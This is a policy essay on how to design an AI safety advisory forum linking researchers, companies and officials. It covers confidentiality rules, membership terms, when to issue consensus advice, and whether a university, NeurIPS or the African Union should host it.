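The Curve, a yearly conference for people from the AI industry and Washington, has recently become more private. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Curve Bends You* that its entire third edition followed the Chatham House Rule by default because AI had become serious business for both groups. He found that this made the event tricky to write about and asked an AI model, Opus 5.5, to check that his account kept to the rule. A forum member who did the same with raw notes would be sending a confidential discussion to an AI company, perhaps one that members had discussed. The forum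 should specify in its rules which AI tools members may use with their notes.

The discussions should be closed, but the forum can publish its membership list, agendas and papers, along with a summary that does not name speakers. Outsiders could then judge the evidence without learning who argued for what.

#### Stable or rotating membership

Trust depends on pairs of people who know each other, and a forum loses these pairs faster than it loses members. Forty members form 780 pairs. With two-year terms, 20 members leave each year, and only 24 per cent of the pairs in the new group have worked together in the forum before. With four-year terms, 10 leave each year and the figure is 56 per cent.

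Long terms have two drawbacks. The field changes quickly, so a specialist who joined to advise on chatbots may know little about agents, and members who have worked together for years can become reluctant to criticise each other.

Four-year terms, with a quarter of the seats changing each year, would keep most of the benefit of stability. Specialists can join by video when the forum needs them for one subject. Government seats should belong to the department, because officials change jobs and their successors will face the same decisions.

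#### Agreed advice or none

Officials sometimes need a single answer from researchers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires some developers to test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Researchers have not agreed what the state of the art is. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide if a law should cover it. If a forum of specialists will not answer such questions, an official may take the answer from whichever company or campaign group offers one first.

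Seeking agreement can also remove the information officials most need. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's climate reports favour expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because scientists can agree on those, and may play down more extreme possibilities. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A statement that all 40 members could sign might therefore leave out those risks, which are the main reason for having a forum on AI safety.

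The forum should publish agreed advice only on narrow technical questions, such as how long to test an agent. The 14 independent researchers would write and sign it, while officials and company employees could comment on drafts. The forum could borrow useful methods from the IPCC, whose scientists try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting and use standard terms to show how likely they think something is. If they still disagree, they can describe the competing interpretations. One statement a year might take 40 days of the technical writer's time, at a cost of about $25,000.

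### Who should host it

A university or research institute that doesn't campaign would suit this forum because it already has offices, accountants and lawyers, though it may charge a lot for them. If the host charged 25 per cent of the forum's other costs instead of the budgeted $88,000, it would receive $188,000 and the total budget would rise to $940,000. The founders should agree in advance that the forum can move its name, records and reserves to another host.

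#### NeurIPS

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, would give the NeurIPS conference a larger role. He argues that many organisations produce evidence about AI and the International AI Safety Report brings it together well, but nobody has a proper process for getting scientists to agree on what it means for policy. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and its reputation could make governments take an agreed position seriously. He thinks the AI summits are too political for this work and that other AI conferences are less broad or less prestigious.

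He proposes three inexpensive trials:

- A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference in December.
- A special category of papers would cover subjects such as surveys of scientists' opinions and analyses of conflicting evidence.
- The conference would hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after it.

Some researchers will object that NeurIPS should stay out of policy, or that they disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and that climate scientists also disagreed strongly when they began. He adds that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

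His answer on money is less convincing. He admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding, but thinks it can manage the problem much as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. A reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to somebody else, but a position on which models the law should cover would affect most of the conference's large sponsors at once, and nobody else could take over the decision.

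NeurIPS has also become a less neutral host since he wrote. In March 2026 it said it would reject papers from any institution under US sanctions, a much wider group than before. Baptista reported for Reuters that China's largest federation for technology professionals stopped funding its members' attendance, and that NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), some Chinese scientists refused to help oversee the conference's reviews, and the damage continued after the apology. The foundation that runs the conference must still obey US sanctions law, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes researchers who would support moving it abroad.

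NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for December and divided them between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. This may help people who cannot get a visa for one of those countries, but it weakens the argument that NeurIPS brings the whole field together in one place. The organisers asked 1,021 people to review workshop proposals and recruited only 353, so a working group that met all year would probably need paid staff.

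NeurIPS would be a poor host for the 40-member forum because the conference draws mainly researchers, and few officials have a reason to attend. It would be much better suited to surveys and debates. If the conference's organizers asked thousands of researchers how long a test of an AI agent should last, the forum could compare their answers with the opinions of its own 14 researchers.

#### The African Union

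A political body would have the opposite strengths. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an annual forum for all 55 members of the African Union (AU). The AU Commission, the union's executive body, would run it for at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on AI safety in Africa, draft model regulations and work with organisations such as Interpol.

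The forum is needed because officials in many African countries may have no AI safety specialist to ask at home. A survey cited by Segun and colleagues found evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 11 of 41 African countries. A ten-year mandate would protect the forum from the changes of host and subject that have affected the AI summits.

However, Segun and colleagues also want the forum to negotiate with global technology companies for fairer terms and better protection for African users. Fifty-five countries could get a better deal together than separately. But company leaders would attend the same forum to exchange knowledge, and they would be less open with people about to bargain with them. Segun and colleagues also look to the private sector and non-profits to help pay for their wider plan, so the AU could end up negotiating with its own sponsors. A separate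 group of government officials should do the bargaining.

The AU's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, called for an annual conference on AI safety and security, but other projects have received more attention. In its *Communiqué* of April 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to explore a centre of excellence on AI and to keep sending it reports on new risks. The Council also encouraged a network of national AI centres but did not mention the conference. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) warn that the AU's many separate initiatives could lead to conflicting policies.

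The AU could reduce that danger by adding the forum to an event it already holds. It began a high-level dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa in May 2025 and planned the next one for its February 2026 summit, when national leaders would already be in the city. Bringing one official from each country to a single separate meeting would cost $82,500 in travel, assuming $1,500 a trip, which is almost as much as the 40-member forum spends on travel in a year. The Commission would still need a small permanent staff to write the yearly report and answer officials' questions between meetings.
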